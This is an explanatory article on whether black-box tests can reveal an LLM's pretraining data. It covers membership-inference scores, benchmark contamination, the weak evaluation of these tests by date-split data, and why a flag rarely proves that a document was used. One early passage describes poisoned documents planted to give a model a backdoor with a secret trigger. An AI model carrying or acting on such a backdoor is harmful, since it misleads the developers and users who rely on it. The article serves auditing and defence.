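# Can Black-Box Tests Reveal What a Language Model Was Trained On?

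## What is hidden about a model's training data, and what can be probed?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its supplier, the organisation that develops it, first trains it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and the body of writing is the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Other organisations, called downstream developers, adapt base models for their own products, and few ever learn what the corpus contained. Researchers have therefore developed ways to test a finished model from outside for traces of particular data. The approach began in privacy research and has spread to copyright disputes and the checking of test scores.

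A developer is choosing between two similarly priced base models for a medical helpline. One scores higher on a benchmark, a public set of questions for comparing models, but its supplier has published nothing about its training data. If that data included the benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, the model may have memorised them, and its score would overstate how well it will do with real callers. Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026) note in their survey, *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, that contamination often inflates the scores of larger models more, because they memorise more.

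The corpus may also have held toxic text, such as harassment, or hazardous text, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. The developer's concern is that the model learned to speak in a toxic way, or learned hazardous knowledge that a user could draw out. Later training may suppress either without removing it, so good behaviour in a demonstration is weak evidence that the model never learned it. The corpus may also have held poisoned data, meaning documents that somebody planted in the hope that the supplier would collect them. Poisoned data can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to create one. A developer who does not know the trigger could run ordinary tests for months without noticing the backdoor.

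Developers who ask a supplier about its training data usually learn little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before (the indicators changed in between), and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. Companies that release a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, are not necessarily open about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and they averaged 30. IBM scored 95, so a supplier can evidently disclose a great deal if it wants to, though a high score does not guarantee that the data is clean. Disclosure laws may change some of this, but a developer choosing a model now has to rely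 mostly on its behaviour.

### What training leaves behind

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the supplier's software goes through the whole corpus and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The loss measures the model's error on a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token.

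Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The kettle boiled over.", which has four tokens after "The" if the full stop counts as one. Before training, the model gives those four tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50. The loss is the average of their negative natural logarithms (4.61, 1.61, 1.39 and 0.69), which is 2.07. After training, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, and the loss is 1.38.

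Most tests of whether a model has seen a text look, directly or indirectly, for a drop like this, but the tester has only the second set of numbers. A loss of 1.38 might result from training, or the sentence might just be easy to guess, and every loss-based membership score has to distinguish these cases. Real drops are also likely to be much smaller than the one in the example. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining typically uses each text only once, and that the corpus is so varied that a single document has little influence.

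### What a tester can get out of a model

With text-only access, the tester can only send prompts and read the generated text. The tester can ask for the rest of a passage, pose benchmark questions, or try inputs that might set off a backdoor. Log-probability access adds the logarithm of each token's probability, which is needed to calculate loss. With weight access, the tester has the model's parameters and can compute the loss of any text, inspect the model's internal activity as it processes that text, and train the model further.

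A developer who downloads a model released by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba therefore has the best available access to it, but knows as little about its training corpus as anyone else.

Researchers often write "black-box" without distinguishing text-only from log-probability access. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the problem of membership inference, which is deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. They described their tester as having black-box access, yet the tester received the model's probability for every possible answer. Their models sorted records into classes, so this was a short list of numbers. For a language model, the equivalent would be a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. By contrast, when Dong (2025) announced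 log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Anyone who reads that a method works in a black-box setting should check what the tester was given.

Log-probabilities have become scarce among closed models. Google has since withdrawn the ones that Dong announced, at least for some Gemini models. A reply to J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, said that Gemini 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers the use of Claude models through OpenAI's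 software, lists such requests as ignored and the corresponding response field as always empty.

Even where a provider returns log-probabilities, they may not be the ones a tester needs. Google's feature covered the token the model chose and its top alternatives, whereas the loss on a suspect document depends on the document's own tokens, whether or not the model would have chosen them. A tester can partly get around this by sending the document up to a given token and looking for the next token among the alternatives, but this takes one request per token and fails whenever the token is not on the list.

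Another useful control is prefill, which lets the tester write the beginning of the model's reply. A tester who suspects that a model has memorised an article can enter the first half as the start of the reply, then see whether the model continues with the second half word for word. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview as rejecting prefill. Prefill also returns an error on Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's migration guide, and can return one on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026. DeepSeek still offers something similar as a beta feature. Without prefill, the tester has to ask for a continuation in an ordinary prompt, and a model trained to follow instructions may decline or summarise the article instead.

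A tester with text-only access can also estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the replies. This works well for a single token with a probability of 0.3, but not for whole passages, because a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of one half would appear about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. Testers usually make the most likely wording appear more often by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, but this is not always possible. Anthropic reports that Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1.

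### Four questions about a hidden corpus

A developer who asks what was in the training data could mean any of these:

1. Was this text seen?
2. Was this collection of texts seen?
3. What share of the corpus was of this kind?
4. Is there something in the corpus that nobody has thought to look for?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a single text was in the training data. Dataset inference does the same for a collection, by pooling weak signals from many texts. Du and colleagues describe two directions that are making tests on pretraining data stronger. One is this pooling, and the other is training hundreds of imitation models for comparison, which takes far more computing power. Membership inference and dataset inference both require the tester to have the candidate text or texts. Testers can easily get a public benchmark, which is one reason contamination is the most testable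 of the developer's worries.

To estimate what share of the training data is of a certain kind, such as toxic text, a tester doesn't need any particular document but does need a definition of that kind, and usually examples of it. For instance, someone has to decide whether a court transcript that quotes threats counts as toxic. The developer also couldn't identify the toxic documents from an estimate that they make up two per cent of the data.

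When testers don't know what to look for, they have no candidate text to check. Extraction, which means getting a model to output text from its training data word for word or nearly so, can help a little, because a tester can start from arbitrary prompts and see what comes out. Du and colleagues distinguish it from membership inference, which only confirms that a text the tester already has was in the training data. But extraction favours whatever the model memorised best, which is not a fair sample of the corpus. Poisoned data is mostly a case of not knowing what to look for. Whoever planted it has good reason to keep the documents and the trigger secret, so the developer must search for a backdoor without knowing what activates it.

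### When does a text count as seen?

All four questions take it for granted that a text either was in the corpus or was not. Tong and colleagues write the idea out formally. For a model *M* with pretraining data *D*, a text *x* counts as seen when

*f*(*M*, *x*) = 1, that is, when some text *x′* in *D* satisfies *b*(*x*, *x′*) = 1,

and as unseen when no such *x′* exists. Here *b* is a matching rule that returns 1 if two texts count as the same. The definition leaves that rule open, and nearly everything depends on it.

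A supplier may exclude a benchmark's own web page from the corpus and still collect a forum post that quotes one of its mathematics questions with a worked answer, a tutor's page that has the question with different numbers, and a Spanish translation. If *b* requires an identical document, the question was unseen. If a shared sentence is enough, the forum post makes it seen, and if *b* is based on meaning, the translation does too. For a developer deciding whether to trust the benchmark score, the forum post is at least as serious a problem as the original page would have been. Someone pursuing a copyright claim might care only about close copies. Detection is also weakest for paraphrases, particularly when testers have little access, according to Tong and colleagues.

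The same ambiguity affects experiments that evaluate the tests. Researchers label each text as a member (in the training data) or a non-member. But a "non-member" news story may share half its sentences with agency reports that were in the training data. If a test flags the story, researchers count that as an error, even though the test may have correctly detected the shared sentences.

A model can also learn what a text contains without having been trained on that text. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that has found a correlation between people's visible traits and their genetic risk of a disease. The correlation holds for the whole population, so the model reveals something about people whose records were never in its training data. For the same reason, a good answer about photosynthesis does not show that any particular textbook was in the training data. If the knowledge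 is hazardous, the developer may not much mind which text it came from, since the danger is the same.

A model may have seen only part of a dataset. Tong and colleagues call a dataset exposed if the model has seen at least one item in it, and they define its exposure score as the fraction of items seen. Suppose a model would get 60% of a 1,000-question benchmark right without having seen any of the questions, and that it correctly answers every question it has seen. If it saw 30 of them, it gains 12 correct answers, or 1.2 percentage points. If it saw 500, it gains 20 points. The benchmark is exposed in both cases, but only the larger gain would be likely to change the developer's choice of model.

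### How to read a test's error rates

Researchers evaluate a test by trying it on a model whose training corpus is public, so that they know the right answers. The counts below are invented.

| | Test returns "seen" | Test returns "not seen" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test's power, which Shokri and colleagues call recall, is the share of members that it flags, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The two figures have to be read together, because a test that flagged everything would have a power of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

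A developer holding a flagged text wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the test's precision, the share of flagged texts that are members. In the table, precision is 86% (300 out of 350), but only because half of the texts were members to begin with. If the same test were applied to 10,000 texts of which 100 are members, it would flag about 30 members and 495 non-members, and precision would fall below 6%.

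Most tests produce a score, and the tester picks the threshold above which a text counts as seen. A stricter threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the power. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. If two members score 5 and 2 and two non-members score 3 and 1, the member scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Because the AUC combines results from all thresholds, two tests with the same AUC can differ considerably at the low false positive rates that an accusation would require.

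A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the model had not seen the data. Suppose a tester pairs each of 20 benchmark questions with a fresh rewording, and the model's loss is lower on the published version in 15 of the pairs. If the model had seen neither version, and the two were equally natural, each pair would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses, which is about 0.02. It is not the probability that the benchmark was absent from the corpus. If the rewordings are clumsier than the originals, the figure of 0.02 is wrong, because the originals would tend to have lower loss even if the model had seen neither version.

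If the tester returns "seen" whenever the p-value is below 0.05, and the coin-toss assumption holds, the false positive rate is at most 5%. Someone who checks 40 benchmarks that were all absent from the training data could still get "seen" for one or two of them.

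## Can a model's outputs show that it was trained on one particular document?

For most documents, a model's outputs can't show that the document was in its training data. Researchers have proposed many membership scores, which are numbers computed from a model's behaviour on a text and meant to differ between texts it was trained on and texts it wasn't. In fair trials on ordinary pretraining text, most of these scores perform close to guessing. Some published results look much better, but many come from trials in which the training texts were years older than the other texts, so a test could succeed by telling old text from new.

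### Scores that use probabilities

The simplest score is the loss. For a text *x* of *n* tokens it is

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The tester flags the text if its loss is low enough. Easy text also has a low loss, so most of the other scores try to correct for how easy the text is. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, set out several of these corrections. ("Attack" is the usual word for such a test.)

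One correction divides the loss by the text's compressed size:

zlib score = *L*(*x*) / zlib(*x*)

Here zlib(*x*) is the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. A page that repeats one sentence fifty times has a low loss, but it also compresses to a very small size, so dividing by zlib(*x*) raises its score. A text that has a low loss even though it compresses badly is more likely to have been in the training data.

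Another correction subtracts the loss of a second model, called the reference model:

reference score = *L*(*x*; model under test) − *L*(*x*; reference model)

If the text's loss is the same under both models, the score is near zero. Ideally, the reference model was trained on similar writing but not on this text. Duan and colleagues found such a model hard to find. Most they tried worked poorly, and because developers collect much the same web pages, a reference model may well have been trained on the text too. A related method, the neighbourhood attack, needs no second model and compares the text's loss with the average loss of slightly altered copies.

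Min-K% averages the loss over only the *k* per cent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. It is based on the idea that an unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text raises those probabilities.

The earlier example sentence was "The kettle boiled over." After training, the model gave the sentence's last four tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, for a loss of 1.38.

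- **Min-K% with *k* = 50.** The two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.50. Their negative logarithms are 3.91 and 0.69, so the score is 2.30.
- **Reference score.** Suppose a reference model gives the same tokens 0.01, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.75. Its loss is 1.65, and the score is 1.38 − 1.65 = −0.27.

To interpret either number, the tester needs scores for comparable sentences that the model has not seen. If those sentences usually score about 3 on Min-K% and about 0 against the reference model, both results suggest that the tested sentence was in the training data.

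Min-K%++ goes further and standardises each token before picking out the lowest ones:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = (log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>) − *μ*<sub>i</sub>) / *σ*<sub>i</sub>

*μ*<sub>i</sub> and *σ*<sub>i</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by the model's probabilities. A probability of 0.02 is low if the model gave nearly all its probability to another word, but fairly high if it spread its probability over thousands of words. The calculation requires the probability of every word in the vocabulary at every position, and providers' log-probability features usually return only some of these.

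The last of the main scores, ReCaLL, measures how the loss changes when the tester puts other text in front:

ReCaLL score = *L*(*x* | *P*) / *L*(*x*)

The prefix *P* is a string of texts that the model was not trained on. An unfamiliar prefix should disrupt the model's predictions more on a memorised text than on other texts, so members should have higher ratios. If the prefix raised the kettle sentence's loss from 1.38 to 1.52, the ratio would be 1.10. The tester needs some known non-members, which can be hard to find when the corpus is secret.

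### Working from text alone

Without log-probabilities, a tester can only sample replies and see how close they come to the suspect text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, do this in three steps. They give the model the beginning of the document and collect many continuations. They then compare each continuation with the real ending, and combine the results into one score, for instance by taking the highest. One of their measures of similarity is coverage:

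coverage = (words of the real ending that fall inside a matching run of at least *m* words) / (all words of the real ending)

If the real ending is "the kettle boiled over and flooded the stove" and the model writes "the kettle boiled over onto the floor", then with *m* = 3 the first four words match and the coverage is 4/8, or 0.5. Coverage reached an AUC of 0.64 on one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An earlier text-only method, which has the model pick the original passage out of a set of paraphrases, reached 0.55.

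Once a long continuation differs from the original by one word, the rest builds on that word, and comparing it with the original is no longer useful. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) therefore introduces SimMIA, which samples one word at a time. The tester gives the model the true text up to a given word, collects a number of guesses at the next word, then adds the true next word and repeats.

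SimMIA also gives partial credit. If the true word is "boiled" and the model offers "boiled" three times and "bubbled" seven times, counting exact matches would give 0.3. SimMIA instead converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity between the guesses and the true word. The result, *s*, is high here because "bubbled" is close in meaning. For a text of *w* words, the final score borrows the prefix idea from ReCaLL:

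SimMIA(*x*) = −(1/*w*) × Σ *s*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *P*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>) / *s*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

For each word from the second onward, the method samples 100 guesses with the prefix and 100 without it, so a 32-word passage takes about 6,200 samples. Yi and Li cut the 100 guesses to 10 on commercial models to save money.

### Near-chance results on the Pile

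In early 2024, Duan and colleagues ran five of the probability-based scores on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training data is a public collection called the Pile, so they could take members from its training portion and non-members from the portion that its makers had held back for testing. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. These are the AUCs for the largest one, where 0.5 is guessing:

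| Source of text | Loss | Zlib | Min-K% | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.582 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| Hacker News (forum) | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 0.565 |
| Generated maths problems | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.495 | 0.512 |
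| GitHub (code) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.559 |

Only code stands out. Duan and colleagues gave two reasons for the poor results elsewhere.

First, a single document leaves little trace when the model goes through a huge corpus about once. Duan and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of epochs, or passes over the data, and the AUC rose steadily with each extra pass. Much of the earlier success of membership inference came from models trained for ten or more epochs.

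The other reason is that "unseen" text is rarely entirely new. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in each non-member also appeared in the training data. The average was above 30% for Wikipedia and arXiv, and 77% for code. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, scores rose sharply, from 0.512 to 0.792 for Min-K% on PubMed Central and from 0.690 to 0.908 for zlib on code. But they warned against building test sets this way, because the filter leaves only the non-members least like the training data, and a tester in practice would also encounter ordinary ones.

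They also altered members slightly to see whether the tests would still flag them. When they replaced one token with a random one, the loss test flagged none of the altered texts, even at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real non-members. Replacing 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning also hid most texts. A test that works well on a document's exact wording could therefore miss a near copy.

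### When a test detects the date

Other researchers reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9 on similar models, both before and after that study. Many of them used WikiMIA, a test set from 2023 that treats Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. These labels are probably right for a model trained between those dates, and they make it easy to find non-members when outsiders can't inspect the model's corpus. But the two groups differ in much more than membership, since articles from 2023 mention people, products and events that did not exist in 2016.

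Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how much this matters in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* by building "blind" classifiers, which never query the model. One found the latest date mentioned in an article and labeled the article a member if that date fell before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members, and a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a text contains, identified 94.7%. The best published attack, Min-K%++, had identified 43.2% using the model's probabilities.

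Das and colleagues' blind classifiers beat the best reported attack on all eight of the test sets they examined, including some whose makers had tried to avoid the problem. One set compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even a one-month gap was enough to help tell the two groups apart, because the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a command in the paper template of a conference with a March deadline. On this set, the blind classifier identified only 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the best attack's 2.5%.

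A blind classifier's success means that these test sets cannot show whether the attacks detected anything about training. Duan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that dates inflate the scores. On the same 12-billion-parameter model, the reference score's AUC for Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796 when they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards.

Hallinan and colleagues acknowledged that WikiMIA has this weakness, and used it because there are few alternatives for closed models. They also built a harder version from two editions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. This removes most of the difference in topic but not the difference in date, and a revised summary may still share many sentences with the edition the model was trained on.

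### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

Holding back part of a public corpus avoids the date problem but can introduce others. If a rare document has two near-identical copies, a researcher who removes overlaps will delete the held-back copy when the other is in the training portion, but will keep both when both are held back. The non-members then contain a different mix of documents from the members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that a bag-of-words classifier had reached AUCs as high as 0.86 on some splits of the Pile cleaned this way.

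This may explain part of the result for code. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.79 for a blind classifier on one such split of GitHub files, compared with 0.81 for loss and 0.85 for the paper's own method. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the blind classifier identified no members and loss identified 37%, so some of the signal in code could come from actual membership.

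Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by using the order of training. A supplier shuffles the corpus before training starts and saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint has processed the text that came before it in the shuffled order but not the text that comes after. Because the order is random, the two groups of text should not differ in date, topic or quality.

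Wang and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from just before the end of the first pass through the data. Four kinds of blind classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the members and non-members match. They then ran six attacks, including loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL, on five models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, most attacks caught about 1% of members, as random flagging would.

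Each AUC had a standard error of about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very weak signal, such as a true AUC of 0.52. The models were also small by current standards. The method works only if the supplier has published the data, the checkpoints and the training order, so a developer cannot use it to validate a test on a closed model.

### How well could a stronger test do?

The attacks so far take little compute, and one that uses more might do better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, one of the strongest known. LiRA uses many reference models instead of one. The tester trains each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so any given text is in the training data of about half the models. The tester then measures the text's loss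 on the models that were trained on it and on those that weren't, and checks which group's losses the target model's loss resembles more.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They trained each target model for one pass over an amount of data suited to its size. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, with about 1 billion, the AUC was 0.553.

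Repetition made training documents much easier to detect. Detection had an AUC of 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained on its data once, and 0.744 when the same model was trained twice on half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.797 after ten passes. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were also easier to detect.

LiRA's results for individual texts were unstable. For many texts in the training data, the chance that LiRA would identify them was close to one half, and retraining the target model with the data in a different order could change the result. An accusation about one document based on LiRA would therefore depend partly on how the supplier happened to shuffle the data.

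Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve in this setting. A downstream developer would be in a worse position than they were, because training 128 imitations of a commercial model would be extremely expensive and the developer would need to know roughly what the supplier had trained it on. But the bound is experimental rather than proven, and it describes averages over web text in fairly small models. When Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, larger models were easier to attack, so attacks might score higher on a very large model. An experiment from October 2026 also showed that some kinds of text are far easier to detect than the average.

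### The gains reported in 2026

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) introduce a method called WPMIA in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. Like SimMIA, WPMIA samples the next word repeatedly, but it uses the samples to estimate the log-probability of the whole text. It then compares the estimate after a prefix of members with the estimate after a prefix of non-members. They report that WPMIA, with text-only access, achieved AUCs of 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

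These results come from WikiMIA-25, a test set that Yi and Li built. Its members are Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are events from March to September 2025. The gap between the two groups is more than eight years, longer than in the original WikiMIA.

WPMIA's dependence on prefixes adds to the doubt. On Pythia and the original WikiMIA, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 without any prefix and about 0.85 with both prefixes. The member prefixes are old articles and the non-member prefixes are recent ones. A recent article may be easier to predict after other recent articles, even if the model saw none of them in training. When Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven texts in each prefix, the AUC fell to 0.49. They conclude that the method needs correctly labelled prefixes, but a method that detected dates rather than membership would have failed in the same way.

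Niu and colleagues also report good results on the Pile, as do Yi and Li, but both teams used the version with the seven-word overlap filter, which Duan and colleagues had shown to inflate scores. In Yi and Li's results, plain loss has an AUC of 0.776 on medical papers with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Duan and colleagues had measured 0.504 for the same score, model and source without the filter.

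Where log-probabilities are available, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, report a smaller gain. They subtract from each token's loss a fraction of the entropy, which measures how widely the model has spread its probability at that point:

token score = loss − *λ* × entropy

They set *λ* to 0.5 and average over the first occurrence of each token. A low loss then counts for more where the model was uncertain. Their method's AUC on WikiMIA was 0.696, against 0.679 for the best rival method, and on a set of Stack Exchange posts it was 0.628, against 0.593. Researchers had split both sets by date. On WikiMIA the method caught 22% of members at a 5% false positive rate, far fewer than the blind classifier caught from the words.

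In *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method that estimates, without labelled examples, which prefixes work best. It does well when members and non-members are clearly different kinds of text, but they report that current methods fail when the two are nearly identical.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful comparison so far, tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models of up to 32 billion parameters with fully public training data. It matched members and non-members on word frequencies, and on date and quality where possible, and blind classifiers scored within 0.02 of chance. The best average AUC was 0.68. Zlib, one of the oldest scores, reached it and beat every newer method that needs no labelled examples. Min-K%++ averaged 0.56 and ReCaLL 0.46. On pretraining text alone,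 no label-free method averaged above 0.61. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the study removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the corpus but applied no equivalent filter to members.

Shi and colleagues also found that some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42 when the groups did not match, and that the changes included both increases and decreases. On one set of web pages about maths, the mismatch raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. A developer therefore cannot correct a flawed trial by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

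The exception was text from purpose-built maths datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose training questions went into OLMo 2, zlib had an AUC of 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.00 for the equivalent OLMo 3 model. Ordinary web pages and forum posts about maths were no easier to detect than other text. The number of copies in the training data does not explain the difference. One set of worked GSM8K solutions was among the easiest to detect although it appeared 1.25 times on average, while a set of web pages that appeared nine times was much harder. A test of one document can therefore work very well for some kinds of text, but a developer would need evidence from a similar model and similar text before relying on it.

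### How much does a flag tell the developer?

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the corpus, using a test with a power of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. A flagged document then has about a 5% chance of being a member (5 out of 104), up from 1% before the test, so the flag is still probably wrong.

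The answer depends heavily on what the developer knew before the test. If other evidence had put the probability that the document was in the corpus at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 83%. That evidence might be that the supplier was known to have collected everything on a particular website.

Even with a better test, most flagged documents can still be non-members if members are rare. On GPT-5-Chat, WPMIA identified 67% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Even if those rates held for fairly chosen non-members, a flagged document from the pool of 10,000 would be only about 12% likely to be a member. The same problem affects the texts that LiRA ranks highest. Of the top 1,000 for one model, 713 were members, but half of all the texts in that experiment were members. If only 1 in 100 had been, equally strong evidence would have made each of those 1,000 texts about 2.5% likely to be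 a member.

In the illustration, a test with 5% power would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 non-members, for half of its flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of comparable texts that the model has certainly not seen, and some researchers argue that nobody can bound the rate at all when the corpus is secret. Such weak evidence is more useful when a tester can pool it across many documents from the same collection.

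## What would make a positive result proof?

A positive result is convincing only if a model that had never seen the text would be unlikely to give the same result. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the supplier can show this for ordinary documents and commercial models. Their example is an author trying to convince a judge that a supplier used a book without permission. A developer checking whether a model was trained on benchmark questions has the same problem. Their main alternative is to insert randomly chosen text into a document before publishing it, because the random choice puts a known limit on the false positive rate.

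### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate with a thought experiment. A supplier has collected a corpus that contains the text *x*, and flips a coin to decide whether to delete *x* before training the model *f*. The false positive rate is

FPR = Pr(the test returns "seen" for *f* and *x*, given that the supplier deleted *x*)

Here the text is fixed and the model varies. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so repeated training on the same corpus without *x* would produce slightly different models. The false positive rate is the share of those models for which the test would wrongly return "seen". To measure it, a tester would have to train many such models. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the corpus or exactly how the supplier trained the model, and couldn't afford to train even one model of that size.

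Testers usually run the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen, and count how many it flags. This keeps the model fixed and varies the text, which can give a very different number. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without *x* ends up, by chance in training, with a loss on *x* of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. Its loss on any other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50% for *x*, but a tester who tried it on the other texts would measure 0%.

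Real models are unlikely to behave so strangely, and a low error rate on thousands of truly comparable texts would be some evidence that a positive result is correct. Finding such texts is the harder problem.

### Later articles, matched articles and unpublished drafts

Texts written after the supplier stopped collecting data are the easiest unseen texts to find. Zhang and colleagues object that these texts differ from older ones in subject and wording, and the blind classifiers succeeded by using those differences.

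A mismatch in the type of text can be just as misleading. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, after adding several thousand documents to the data. Most of the added text came from scientific papers. They then compared groups of 13 arXiv papers they had not added with StackExchange posts they had not added either. The comparison wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because training on some arXiv papers had made other arXiv papers more predictable to the model too.

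Some researchers try to remove the mismatch by comparing texts from just before and just after the supplier's cutoff date, such as arXiv papers from two neighbouring months. Zhang and colleagues accept that this helps, but a tester can then draw conclusions only about texts published shortly before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include text from after the official date. The test may also have little chance of finding anything. If the supplier copied arXiv a year before the cutoff, the corpus will contain none of the papers from the final month, even though it contains thousands of older ones.

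A publisher could instead compare an article with its own unpublished drafts, which the supplier cannot have collected. But the final version is usually more polished, so a model might predict it better even without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues' more serious objection is that publishing a text changes other texts on the web.

In one thought experiment, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A supplier trains a model on a corpus that includes Wikipedia but no excerpts of the books. The model will still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text about Leo Osborne, because the corpus contains so much else about Harry Potter. Someone who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the book. A fair comparison would need a model from a world in which Rowling had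 picked the other name and everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

Tests also often flag unseen examples that resemble a training example, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They pointed out that the accused could use this to discredit an auditor in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive score cannot prove a claim about one particular record.

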